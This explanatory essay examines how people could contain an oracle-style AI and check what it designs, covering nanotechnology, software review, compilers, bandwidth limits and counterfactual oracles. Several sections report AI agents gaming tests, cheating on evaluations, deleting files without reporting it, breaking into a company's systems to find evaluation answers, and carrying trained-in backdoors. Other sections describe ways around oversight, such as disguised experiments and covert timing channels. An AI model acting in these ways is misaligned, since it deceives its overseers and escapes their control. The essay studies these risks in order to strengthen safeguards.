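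The comparison seems too pessimistic. Physicists already know the laws that govern carbon and silicon atoms, but calculating their consequences is difficult. Exact calculation is hopeless for anything as large as a nanomachine, so scientists use approximations. Defenders of the one-shot view reply that some of these are already quite accurate, and that an AI could invent better ones. The AI also wouldn't have to simulate every atom in a machine, just as engineers who understand a transistor can treat it as a simple part and design a chip with billions of them.

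CBN's results are a rare test of how well such calculations work. When Blue and colleagues pull their original tool away from the surface, either of two bonds might break, and which one breaks largely determines whether the carbon stays behind. They calculated that the two bonds differ in strength by only about half a per cent, too little to predict the outcome. For the redesigned tool, they replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which made the calculated difference about ten times as large. They expected the new tool to favour removing silicon, and it removed silicon every time.

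An AI could copy this approach and use only reactions where the calculations leave a wide margin, but it would then have fewer reactions to work with, which was Smalley's worry. For example, it would have rejected one of the most useful reactions that anyone has found. Cowie and colleagues used the original tool on silicon covered with hydrogen, where the calculated strengths were again nearly equal, and the carbon stayed in place more than 90 per cent of the time.

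Calculations can also give conflicting results. When members of the Nanofactory Collaboration simulated a tool for placing carbon on diamond, it failed in four runs out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it worked every time. Without an experiment, it is hard to know which result to believe.

Those who doubt that an AI could succeed also argue that small chances of error add up. If a design depends on 100 independent guesses about chemistry, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.6 per cent. Those who think an AI could succeed reply that it needs only one workable route and can try many at once. Fifty unrelated designs, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, would give it a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. They add that a good design can tolerate some wrong guesses, or test itself and adjust.

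Fifty designs help much less if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. A contained AI would also have to persuade people to build all fifty, even as most of them failed. The argument that one route is enough is therefore stronger for an AI that can secretly hire several laboratories than for an oracle. Operators could also refuse to build anything that runs experiments on itself.

Better evidence could change minds on both sides. For example, before CBN tries a new tool, an AI could predict how often the tool will work on several surfaces, with the predictions kept sealed until the experiments are over. If AIs predicted well for tools quite unlike earlier ones, the case for needing experiments would be weaker. If much more capable models still needed about as many prototypes as people do, Yudkowsky's side should become less confident.

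At present it seems very unlikely that any AI could design a self-copying machine of this kind without new experiments. Only about one in 18 AI-written genomes worked, even though they were closely based on a familiar virus, and biologists know far more about viruses than anyone knows about nanomachines. It would be rash to say the same of a single new tool or a small device, since Blue and colleagues got one important change right the first time.

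### Experiments as chances to stop

If an AI needs experiments to develop a design, its operators can judge the work in stages rather than all at once when the design is finished. They can ask what each experiment is for, decide whether to run it, and decide how much of the result to return to the AI. Suppose the AI needs 200 experiments, and each gives the operators a 2 per cent chance of noticing something that makes them stop. If those chances are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that they will stop before the end.

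The chances may not be independent, because people who don't understand the chemistry in the first experiment may not understand it in the last. The operators can still stop for other reasons, such as learning that a similar AI has deceived someone or deciding that nobody should build the machine. The nanobot essay suggests that operators could delay such a project by years with a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

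An AI could try to disguise its experiments as work on something else. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't get it far, because most of what it needs to know is specific to nanomachines, and experiments on other subjects wouldn't reveal it. Drexler's account of the work supports this. He told Smalley that a nanofactory would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages, and that a collection of unrelated science projects could not produce one. If a town asks its oracle for a better pump and the oracle requests data on how carbon atoms behave on cold silicon, the town should question the request.

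This protection is much weaker if the operators want a nanofactory. Every experiment would then have an innocent explanation, and the AI could use the same results to plan a hidden function. The operators would also be more reluctant to stop as they got closer to finishing, especially if they thought a competitor was close behind. The essay warns particularly about people who want nanobots in order to stop others from building dangerous AI. They might do almost anything the AI asked, which would make the AI far more dangerous than it was in its box.

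Operators could also lose these chances by automating the work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that moves individual molecules to build materials. Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026) reports that the system spent more than 25 hours moving them one at a time to make a structure with electronic properties the researchers had chosen beforehand. Using AI for this is sensible, since few people would want to do it by hand. But if operators connected a contained AI directly to such a microscope, it could run experiments without waiting for their approval, as it could in an automated biology laboratory. They could keep most of the benefit by having separate, simpler software run experiments that people had approved, and by reading the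 results before passing them on.

There would probably be far fewer chances to stop once someone had a working nanofactory. By then its builders would have done most of the basic experiments, and a new product might be more like a new circuit board, which a good engineer can often get right the first time. Peterson and colleagues expect people to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, and suggest using that time to design defences. An AI with aims of its own could use the same time to prepare designs for the factory to build. It would make sense to agree on rules for what a nanofactory may build before anyone has one, much as governments are now trying to make DNA suppliers check their orders.

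### If the machines prove impossible

Smalley may turn out to be right that there is little reason to fear a swarm of self-copying diamond robots. A machine that copied itself outdoors would have to gather materials and energy from its surroundings while protecting its reactive tools from air and water, which would quickly ruin them. Living cells do this with soft, flexible molecules in water, and some chemists think that any machine that managed it would end up much more like a cell than a diamond robot.

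This would not affect the argument about biological designs, because cells and viruses already exist. Drugs, pumps and other products that don't copy themselves could still have hidden functions, contain unintentional errors or be misused. The essay that casts doubt on one-shot nanobots also says there are probably much easier ways for an AI to kill people.

However, an AI would lose its fastest route to independence. It would still depend on people, or on a great many ordinary robots, so people would have more time to notice that something was wrong. But that dependence wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that made a mistake or didn't care about its own survival.

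People who have used nanotechnology as their main example should also become somewhat less confident if that example fails. They may be right that a smarter mind would find another route, but they presumably chose this one because it seemed among the most convincing.

Nanotechnology could also advance but stop short of Drexler's factories. CBN's researchers may learn to place atoms reliably without ever making a machine that copies itself, and they hope to use the method for electronics and quantum devices. Such devices would spread no faster than people could make and sell them. But if an AI had designed one, inspectors might have to examine it atom by atom to confirm that the makers had built only what the engineers asked for.

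## How does code differ from designs that must be built?

A program is a design that a computer can run without anyone having to build anything. If the town asks a contained AI for software to control its pumps, the software could be running a few minutes after the AI delivers it. Nobody needs to order DNA, recruit patients or set up a laboratory first, and each of those steps would have given people a chance to stop.

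Software also spreads as fast as its users allow. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, a human mistake that involved no AI. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

In other ways code is much easier to accept safely. Engineers can run the pump software on a computer with no network connection, using simulated pumps and a simulated river. They can wipe the machine and repeat a test from the same starting point, which doctors can't do with a patient. They can also run far more tests. A large drug trial might have 3,000 patients, but engineers can simulate three million days, giving them a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears on one day in a million. If the software still misbehaves in use, the town can usually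 go back to the old version.

Going back doesn't undo everything the software did, such as letting water out of the reservoir or sending a password to a stranger. Tests also help only if the program behaves in them as it will in use. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a hidden software function that applied the full pollution controls only during official tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The cars passed the official tests, and researchers exposed the function by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

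### How much code people already accept from AI

The argument about poison pills assumes that people will build things they don't understand. For software this assumption needs little defence, because people already accept AI-written code in bulk. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the filing also said that daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from such figures, but it could get into legal trouble for misstating them to investors.

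The best-documented single case is Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and its developers were tired of repeatedly fixing the same kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all of it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. He supervised the work alone, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time, and it took 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

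Claude translated about 48,700 lines of the original a day. The change that Sumner finally accepted added 1,009,272 lines, or about 91,800 a day.

People read code much more slowly than that. A study at the networking company Cisco, which Dr. Dobb's magazine summarised, found that reviewers got the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less, and became much less effective after about an hour. The programmer Mike Conley quotes a similar finding that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average in 87 per cent of cases.

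Reading the new version of Bun once, at 300 lines an hour, would take about 3,400 hours. That is nearly four years of work for a reviewer who manages four careful hours a day, which is probably a generous estimate. Keeping pace with Claude would have required about 76 such reviewers. The older practice of formal meetings was even slower. In the 1990s, Porter and colleagues reported that a release of Lucent's telephone-switching software with about half a million new and changed lines could require roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. At that rate, Bun would have needed about 3,000 inspections.

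The comparison is a little unfair, because reviewers can check a translation against the original, which makes it easier to review than new code. But the comparison still shows that nobody carefully read all the code before accepting it, and Sumner doesn't claim that anyone did.

To check the code, Sumner relied mainly on tests and other copies of Claude. Bun already had a large set of tests that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and on one version of Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in that code. These reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

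The result seems good. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), and his team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and he writes that "barely anyone noticed". Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but many other people use Bun and would complain if it kept crashing.

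Bun was close to an ideal case, though. The old program defined what the new one should do, and years of work had gone into the tests. A town that asks for new pump software has no old program to match and no such tests. Even 1.4 million checks can only show that Bun still does what its developers thought to check, and they might not reveal extra behavior that the old version never had.

### What happened to review at one company

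Bun's rewrite was one unusual project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed an ordinary software business from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

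He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's monthly output with the same person's output before using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't would have been misleading, because the early users were already much more productive. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as pressure from the target. It can't remove the effect of other changes a developer made when they started using AI.

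By the tenth month, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. In their more cautious analysis, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change got bigger.

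Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

These percentages understate the increase in code added without human review. For every 100 changes the company used to make, about 11 had no human reviewer. It now makes about 310 changes in the same time, and about 99 have no human reviewer, roughly nine times as many.

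This company isn't alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, reports that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had in early 2024, before AI tools were in use. The figure for changes with no trace of AI was 46 per cent, so people seem to be reading all changes less closely.

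The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) declined slightly. He and colleagues also looked for a surge of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes and didn't find one. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show much more than that.

A revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults. The rate can also hold steady while the number of reverts grows. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer were up by an estimated 1.4 times and all pull requests by 1.8 times, so the revert rate fell even though the number of reverts rose. Some faults take years to matter, and engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

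The revert rate is almost no evidence of whether changes contain hidden functions, because nobody reverts a change over something they haven't noticed. If one in every thousand changes at this company had contained a well-hidden function, the graph of reverts would probably look the same.

### Thompson's lecture

More reviewers would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, concluded in a lecture published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that nobody can establish what a program does just by reading its source code, the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler usually translates that text into the instructions a computer follows, so anyone who trusts the source is also trusting the compiler and other tools. Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code you didn't create entirely yourself.

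Almost nobody can meet that standard. People instead trust compilers because thousands of others use them and their makers have reputations to lose. These are decent reasons when people write the compilers, but they become weaker if one AI writes both the programs and the tools that process them.

AIs have started to write such tools. Claude rewrote Bun, which prepares other people's source code to run. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong with it. But if a contained AI supplied both the town's pump software and its compiler, the town's engineers would face the problem Thompson described, because the compiler could add a backdoor that they wouldn't find however carefully they read the source code.

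### Checking that the program matches the source

Engineers have since found ways to narrow this gap, including reproducible builds. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the tools record details such as the time and folder names. Debian, which distributes a free operating system, and many other projects have worked to remove these differences so that anyone who follows the same instructions gets an identical file.

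If five organisations separately build the pump software and all get the file that the town received, the town knows that nobody altered its copy after compilation, unless someone altered all five builds in the same way. The source could still be harmful, and if all five used the same faulty compiler, they would get the same faulty file.

Independent compilation checks whether a compiler matches its source code. David A. Wheeler published a method in 2005 that uses a second compiler from a different maker. Engineers use the second compiler to compile the first compiler's source code, then use the result to compile that source code again. They compare the final file with their existing copy of the first compiler. If builds are reproducible and the two files match, the existing copy corresponds to its source. The second compiler needn't be good or fast, and it could even contain sabotage, as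 long as that sabotage doesn't affect this task.

The guarantee depends on the two compilers being independent. This was a reasonable assumption when different teams had written them in different decades. A match would be much less reassuring if the same AI had written or helped maintain both, just as two copies of one AI are poor checks on each other. It would be sensible to keep a few compilers written before AI could write one for this purpose, though someone would still have to read the source.

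### Limiting what a program can do

The town can also protect itself without understanding the program, by limiting what the program can access. It can give the pump software access only to the water-level readings and the pump switches. If the limits work, the software can't read the town's tax records, even if the AI wrote it to do so. These limits apply the idea of the box to the AI's program.

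Limiting access works better for programs than for an oracle, because most programs have a narrow job. But a program can still do harm with the permissions it needs. Software that controls a reservoir's pumps can run them at the wrong time, and blocking its access to unrelated data, such as tax records, won't prevent that. The limits are also software, and they have faults that AI has become good at finding. The most useful protection may be a separate device, simple enough for an engineer to understand in an afternoon, that cuts the power if the reservoir falls too low.

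A program's permissions also tend to grow. A program that only advises the operator of a town's pumps is safer than one that controls them, but someone has to be on duty at night to follow its advice. After a year without a mistake, the town will probably let the program control the pumps itself.

### Programs that come with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula proposed making a program's supplier responsible for proving it safe. The receiver first publishes a safety policy, a precise list of things a program must not do. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the receiver uses a small trusted checker to confirm that the proof is valid and applies to the program as it arrived.

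The receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier or the compiler, because the proof is about the machine instructions. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula and Peter Lee had tried this on small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system, where a bad memory access could crash the computer. Because the proofs ruled out such accesses in advance, the filters didn't need safety checks while running and were faster than the alternatives.

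This is almost exactly what one would want from a contained AI. Finding the proof can be very hard, but the AI does that work, and checking the proof is routine, as with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Code is also better suited to proof than a physical pump. Engineers have a fairly accurate mathematical model of what each instruction does, because processors follow published rules, but they have no such model of the rock under the town.

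There is good evidence that such proofs prevent real faults. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers by generating random programs and looking for wrong translations. They reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a formal proof that most of its translation preserves a program's meaning. They spent about six years of computer time testing CompCert and could not find a wrong translation in its latest version. The errors they had found in earlier versions were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

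Cost used to be the main objection to requiring formal proofs that code is correct. Researchers proved the operating-system kernel seL4 correct in 2009, but the proof took about 20 person-years for only about 8,700 lines of C. Few operators would pay for that much work. AI now writes millions of lines of formal proofs, so operators could reasonably start to demand them for much larger programs.

The policy is harder to get right. It is valuable and achievable to prove that the pump software never reads memory it shouldn't, or never runs the motor above a set speed. But software that obeyed both rules could still drain the reservoir every August. A rule about the reservoir would need a model of the river and the weather, which brings back the difficulty with physical pumps. There is also a small risk that the checker has a bug, or that the processor doesn't behave as its manual describes.

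### Cheating on tasks

Many AI systems already produce code that isn't what it appears to be. Reward hacking, or cheating, means getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary that the model should have respected counts as cheating.

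The table gives the average share of runs in which some of these models cheated. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
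| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates vary enormously, so developers can evidently do a lot about cheating. They also depend heavily on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by METR that an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at some early programming tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for rule-breaking in its own evaluations and regards its results as minimum estimates, because the monitor misses some cases. All the frontier models AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. None of these rates can be used to predict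 how often a town's pump software will be a fake.

Cheating also spreads between AIs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected by a reviewer.

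This is a problem for anyone who plans to have a team of AIs check one another. It supports Sumner's decision to show his reviewers only the change, and it suggests that operators should mark a rejected cheat and also remove it from the shared record. It also shows that many AIs can misbehave in the same way without agreeing to.

### Evidence of planned hidden functions

An AI that cheats on the pump software hands over something that doesn't do the job, and the town has a fair chance of finding out when the water stops. Planting a hidden function is different, because the software does the job well and also serves some later purpose. To do this, the AI needs an aim that outlasts the task, which cheating doesn't require. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. That was careless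 and rather dishonest, but it doesn't look like part of a plan.

Cheating can still do serious harm. In one of the break-ins of summer 2026, a group of OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation to improve their score.

Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. According to InternetUA, Anthropic published research in August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It is therefore reasonable to treat a high cheating rate as a warning about a model's aims, but a low rate does not show that those aims are safe, since an AI with long-term plans would have good reason not to cheat on small tasks.

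There is very little direct evidence of AIs planting hidden functions on their own initiative. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and only 15 as hidden backdoors, which are secret ways into a system. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an unexplained password that a user finds in a program may just be the result of sloppy work.

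In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to write sound code in some circumstances and code with security weaknesses in others. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that a model would develop this behaviour without being deliberately trained to.

No confirmed case of an AI doing this unprompted in ordinary use appears to be public. This is mildly reassuring, since so much AI-written code is now running and many people would like to be the first to find a case. But people are reading a shrinking share of that code, and even human sabotage can be hard to spot. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux computers. He found it after noticing that logging in to a machine took about half a second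 longer than it should, not by reviewing the code.

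## Does it help to limit the size and kind of answers?

People who can't check everything an AI gives them could limit its answers. An oracle that may only answer "yes" or "no" can't give them software, so it can't give them pump software with a backdoor. Such limits protect people, but mostly by ruling out the designs that made the AI worth consulting.

### How much an answer can carry

An AI's output bandwidth is the amount of information its answers can carry out of the box, measured in bits. A choice among *n* possible answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit. If the AI can also answer "undetermined", each answer carries up to about 1.58 bits, and 100 answers carry up to about 158.

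A design file of one megabyte holds 8 million bits. An oracle would need about 5 million three-way answers to convey it, which would take nearly ten years at one answer a minute, day and night. The table gives a few other sizes.

| Output | Bits | Three-way answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 7 |
| A viral genome of 5,400 letters | 10,800 | about 6,800 |
| A page of plain text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | about 15,000 |
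| A one-megabyte design file | 8,000,000 | about 5 million |

A limit of a few hundred bits excludes everything here except the choice from a list. But the size of a design doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. The genome is much smaller than most pump drawings, and the AI could send it in less than five days at one answer a minute.

The number of bits needed also depends on what people already have. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of a million, so a town with a catalogue of a million pump designs could get a complete design by asking 20 questions. If the town already has drawings from somewhere else and asks the AI whether they are safe to build, a single false "yes" could do as much harm as a sabotaged design. Limiting bandwidth restricts what the AI adds but not what people do with it, so someone with two plans for wrecking a dam would need only one bit to learn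 which would work.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much ten yes-or-no answers can convey. Haiku, a small Claude model, tried problems in mathematics, science and programming, asked the more capable Opus ten questions, and then revised its answers. Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that only a stronger model had solved before on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

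Haiku achieved much of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own ten questions, it solved 19 per cent of the school mathematics problems it had previously missed, compared with 23 per cent when Opus answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 per cent. Opus could even see the correct solutions while answering. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped very little.

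The main obstacle seems to have been Haiku's choice of questions. In one algebra problem, Haiku asked about each step of its work and Opus confirmed them all, but Haiku never asked about its setup, which was wrong. A town could make the same mistake by asking an oracle ten questions about a pump's motor and none about the neighbours' wells. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, Haiku's score on programming problems rose from 38 to 52 per cent. But the questions Opus writes also carry information, so that version no longer limits Opus to ten bits.

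Operators would also have to control the timing of answers. If an oracle can choose any second in an hour to reply, its choice can carry nearly 12 bits, while a "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit. Lampson's covert channels included leaks of this sort. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would close this channel.

AI companies already limit how much data can leave their computers, but they do so to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes limits meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the Haiku experiment, assumes that a model takes up about one terabyte and that a laboratory sends out about a terabyte of text a day. At that rate, a thief would need a day to remove the model. If the laboratory could compress its text as tightly as in the experiment,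 it could lower the limit until the theft took 250 days.

A one-megabyte design would still get out in about 22 seconds. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that upload limits suit model weights because weights are so large, unlike emails or source code. The limits do almost nothing to contain a design, which is usually small and may be something the operators asked for.

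### Questions that people could answer themselves

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a much stricter rule. People would ask a superintelligent AI only questions that they could eventually answer without it. Each question would have two possible answers that were equally likely as far as people knew, and experts would review it before anyone asked it.

His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally promising and asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one works, finding it takes four and a half years on average when the scientist chooses at random, and a correct answer saves a year and a half. With a false answer, it takes six years. Patients would suffer from the delay, but the scientist might have made the same choice by tossing a coin.

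This argument works well for a single question, as long as people would have been willing to test either cure anyway. It is weaker for a long series of questions. One hundred two-way choices can lead to about 10<sup>30</sup> different results, and an AI that makes every choice can steer towards a result that coin tosses would practically never reach. For the argument to hold, the scientist would have to accept every combination of answers, not just each answer separately.

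Critics object that hardly any useful question meets all the conditions. Experts don't need a superintelligence for a question they can answer in an afternoon, and if a question would take them years, they may not know that both answers are equally likely or that both are harmless. Critics also doubt that people would keep to the rule, since good one-bit answers would tempt them to ask for two bits, then a reason, then a drawing.

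The first objection seems too strong. Engineers, doctors and investors often have to choose between two reasonable options, and choosing well could save years of work. But the proposal rules out asking for a new design, since people can't list the two possible answers before they know the design. Yampolskiy hoped only that his protocol might delay the dangers of superintelligence.

### The counterfactual oracle

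Armstrong and O'Rourke get their counterfactual oracle to answer as if nobody will read it by rewarding it only when nobody does. Suppose the town wants to know how much water it will use next summer. The procedure would be:

1. The town defines the quantity *F*, here the number of millions of litres, and how an automatic system will measure it.
2. The oracle writes down a prediction, *o*, which nobody sees yet.
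3. A random device that the oracle can't influence decides whether to erase the prediction. It might do so once in 100 times.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then do they read the prediction.
5. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the prediction. The automatic system keeps a copy, waits until the summer is over and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

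The formula for the reward is

*R* = *I<sub>E</sub>* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a score for accuracy. One suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the oracle by the square of its error. Suppose the oracle thinks that the town is equally likely to use 40 or 60 million litres. If it answers 50, it will be wrong by 10 either way, for a penalty of 100. If it answers 40, the penalty will be 0 or 400, which averages 200. It does best by reporting its true average expectation.

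A prediction of 90 might frighten people into giving the oracle more computers, but only if they read it, and in that case the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that even a superintelligent oracle would have no incentive to manipulate its readers if maximizing this reward is its only goal and it can't tamper with the automatic system.

### A prediction about a world where nobody read it

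The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction, which can be quite different from what happens if somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company might earn 6 if the prediction was erased, but 7.8 if investors saw a prediction of 6 and reacted to it. Training reduced the network's error to zero for erased predictions, but not for published ones.

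This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. If the oracle predicts a water shortage and the town prevents it, the prediction was useful even though it turned out false. The paper also offers a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so no real answers are lost.

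Assuming that nobody will read the answer is a drawback for many other questions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the answer already knows the assumption is false. Asking instead for a prediction that stays true after people read it creates another problem, because several answers may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. If investors see 10 per cent, they stay away and 10 per cent comes true. If they see 90 per cent, they invest and 90 per cent comes true, so the oracle's choice of number affects whether the company succeeds.

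Heitzig proposes that the oracle give a set of values, selected by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves the oracle no choice. For simple questions about probability, and under a mild assumption, the set is a range from what would happen if the oracle gave no answer to the value people would reach if they kept asking until the answer stopped changing. For the imaginary company, the same idea would presumably give a range from 6 to 10.5. This seems a sensible way to limit the oracle's influence, though a founder may find a wide range hard to use.

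### Does the oracle care only about this question?

The counterfactual oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on erased answers. If one answer in 100 is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000 answers. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning but leave fewer answers for people to use.

The town also cannot ask again after an erasure. If the oracle expects that, it will predict a world in which people read the second answer, and influencing them could matter again. In *Oracle paper*, a discussion of the design, Armstrong considers an oracle that assumes all the repeated answers will be erased too. With three attempts and a 1 per cent chance of erasure each time, all three answers are erased once in a million times. He adds that the person asking would probably be behaving quite strangely by then.

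A reader in that discussion raised a more serious problem. An oracle with long-term plans could give the same manipulative answer every time, so that somebody would eventually read it and set the oracle free. Armstrong replied that the design assumes an oracle whose goals don't extend past the current question, and that people can in theory build one because they choose what it is rewarded for.

That may be harder than it sounds. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, showed in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) that the design amounts to ordinary training on a random sample of questions. The oracle can't tell which questions are in the sample, so good behaviour on those should carry over to the rest. But training might still produce an AI with different aims from the ones its developers rewarded, and the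 formula removes a motive only from an AI that cares about the formula.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to address this during training. They would train a predictor on a fixed collection of statements and never reward it for the effects of its answers. The data would separate facts from claims somebody made, so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals rather than copy them. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. They prove a bound on that chance, but the bound depends on assumptions about training. They also specify what the data preparation must achieve, but don't yet provide a method for it.

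### Why a new design is a poor fit

A counterfactual oracle's automatic system could score a hidden pump design only by building the pump without anyone seeing it, which would be more dangerous than reading the drawings. Armstrong and O'Rourke note a similar limit in medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people actually test the treatment after the answer is erased.

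In his 2019 post *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask such oracles. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it predict what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. The town could ask which pump its own engineers would design in a year. After an erasure, the engineers would spend the year designing one, and software would compare their drawings with the oracle's. The other 99 times in 100, the town would get the oracle's drawings at once.

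This comes closest to getting a design safely, and it would be very useful if it worked. But the pump would be no better than one people could have made, and would probably repeat their mistakes about groundwater. The comparison is also hard to automate, because two drawings can look nearly identical but differ in the one part that matters.

Another contestant, cousin_it, won $150 for finding a stranger flaw. Suppose the engineers would have consulted a second oracle during their year, and its answer would have depended on a third oracle's prediction of the year after. Through a chain of ten such predictions, text that a hostile AI might write ten years from now could reach the town today. The town could break the chain by using no oracles for a year after an erasure. It would also have to stop its engineers from using anyone else's, which might be difficult in a world full of AI.

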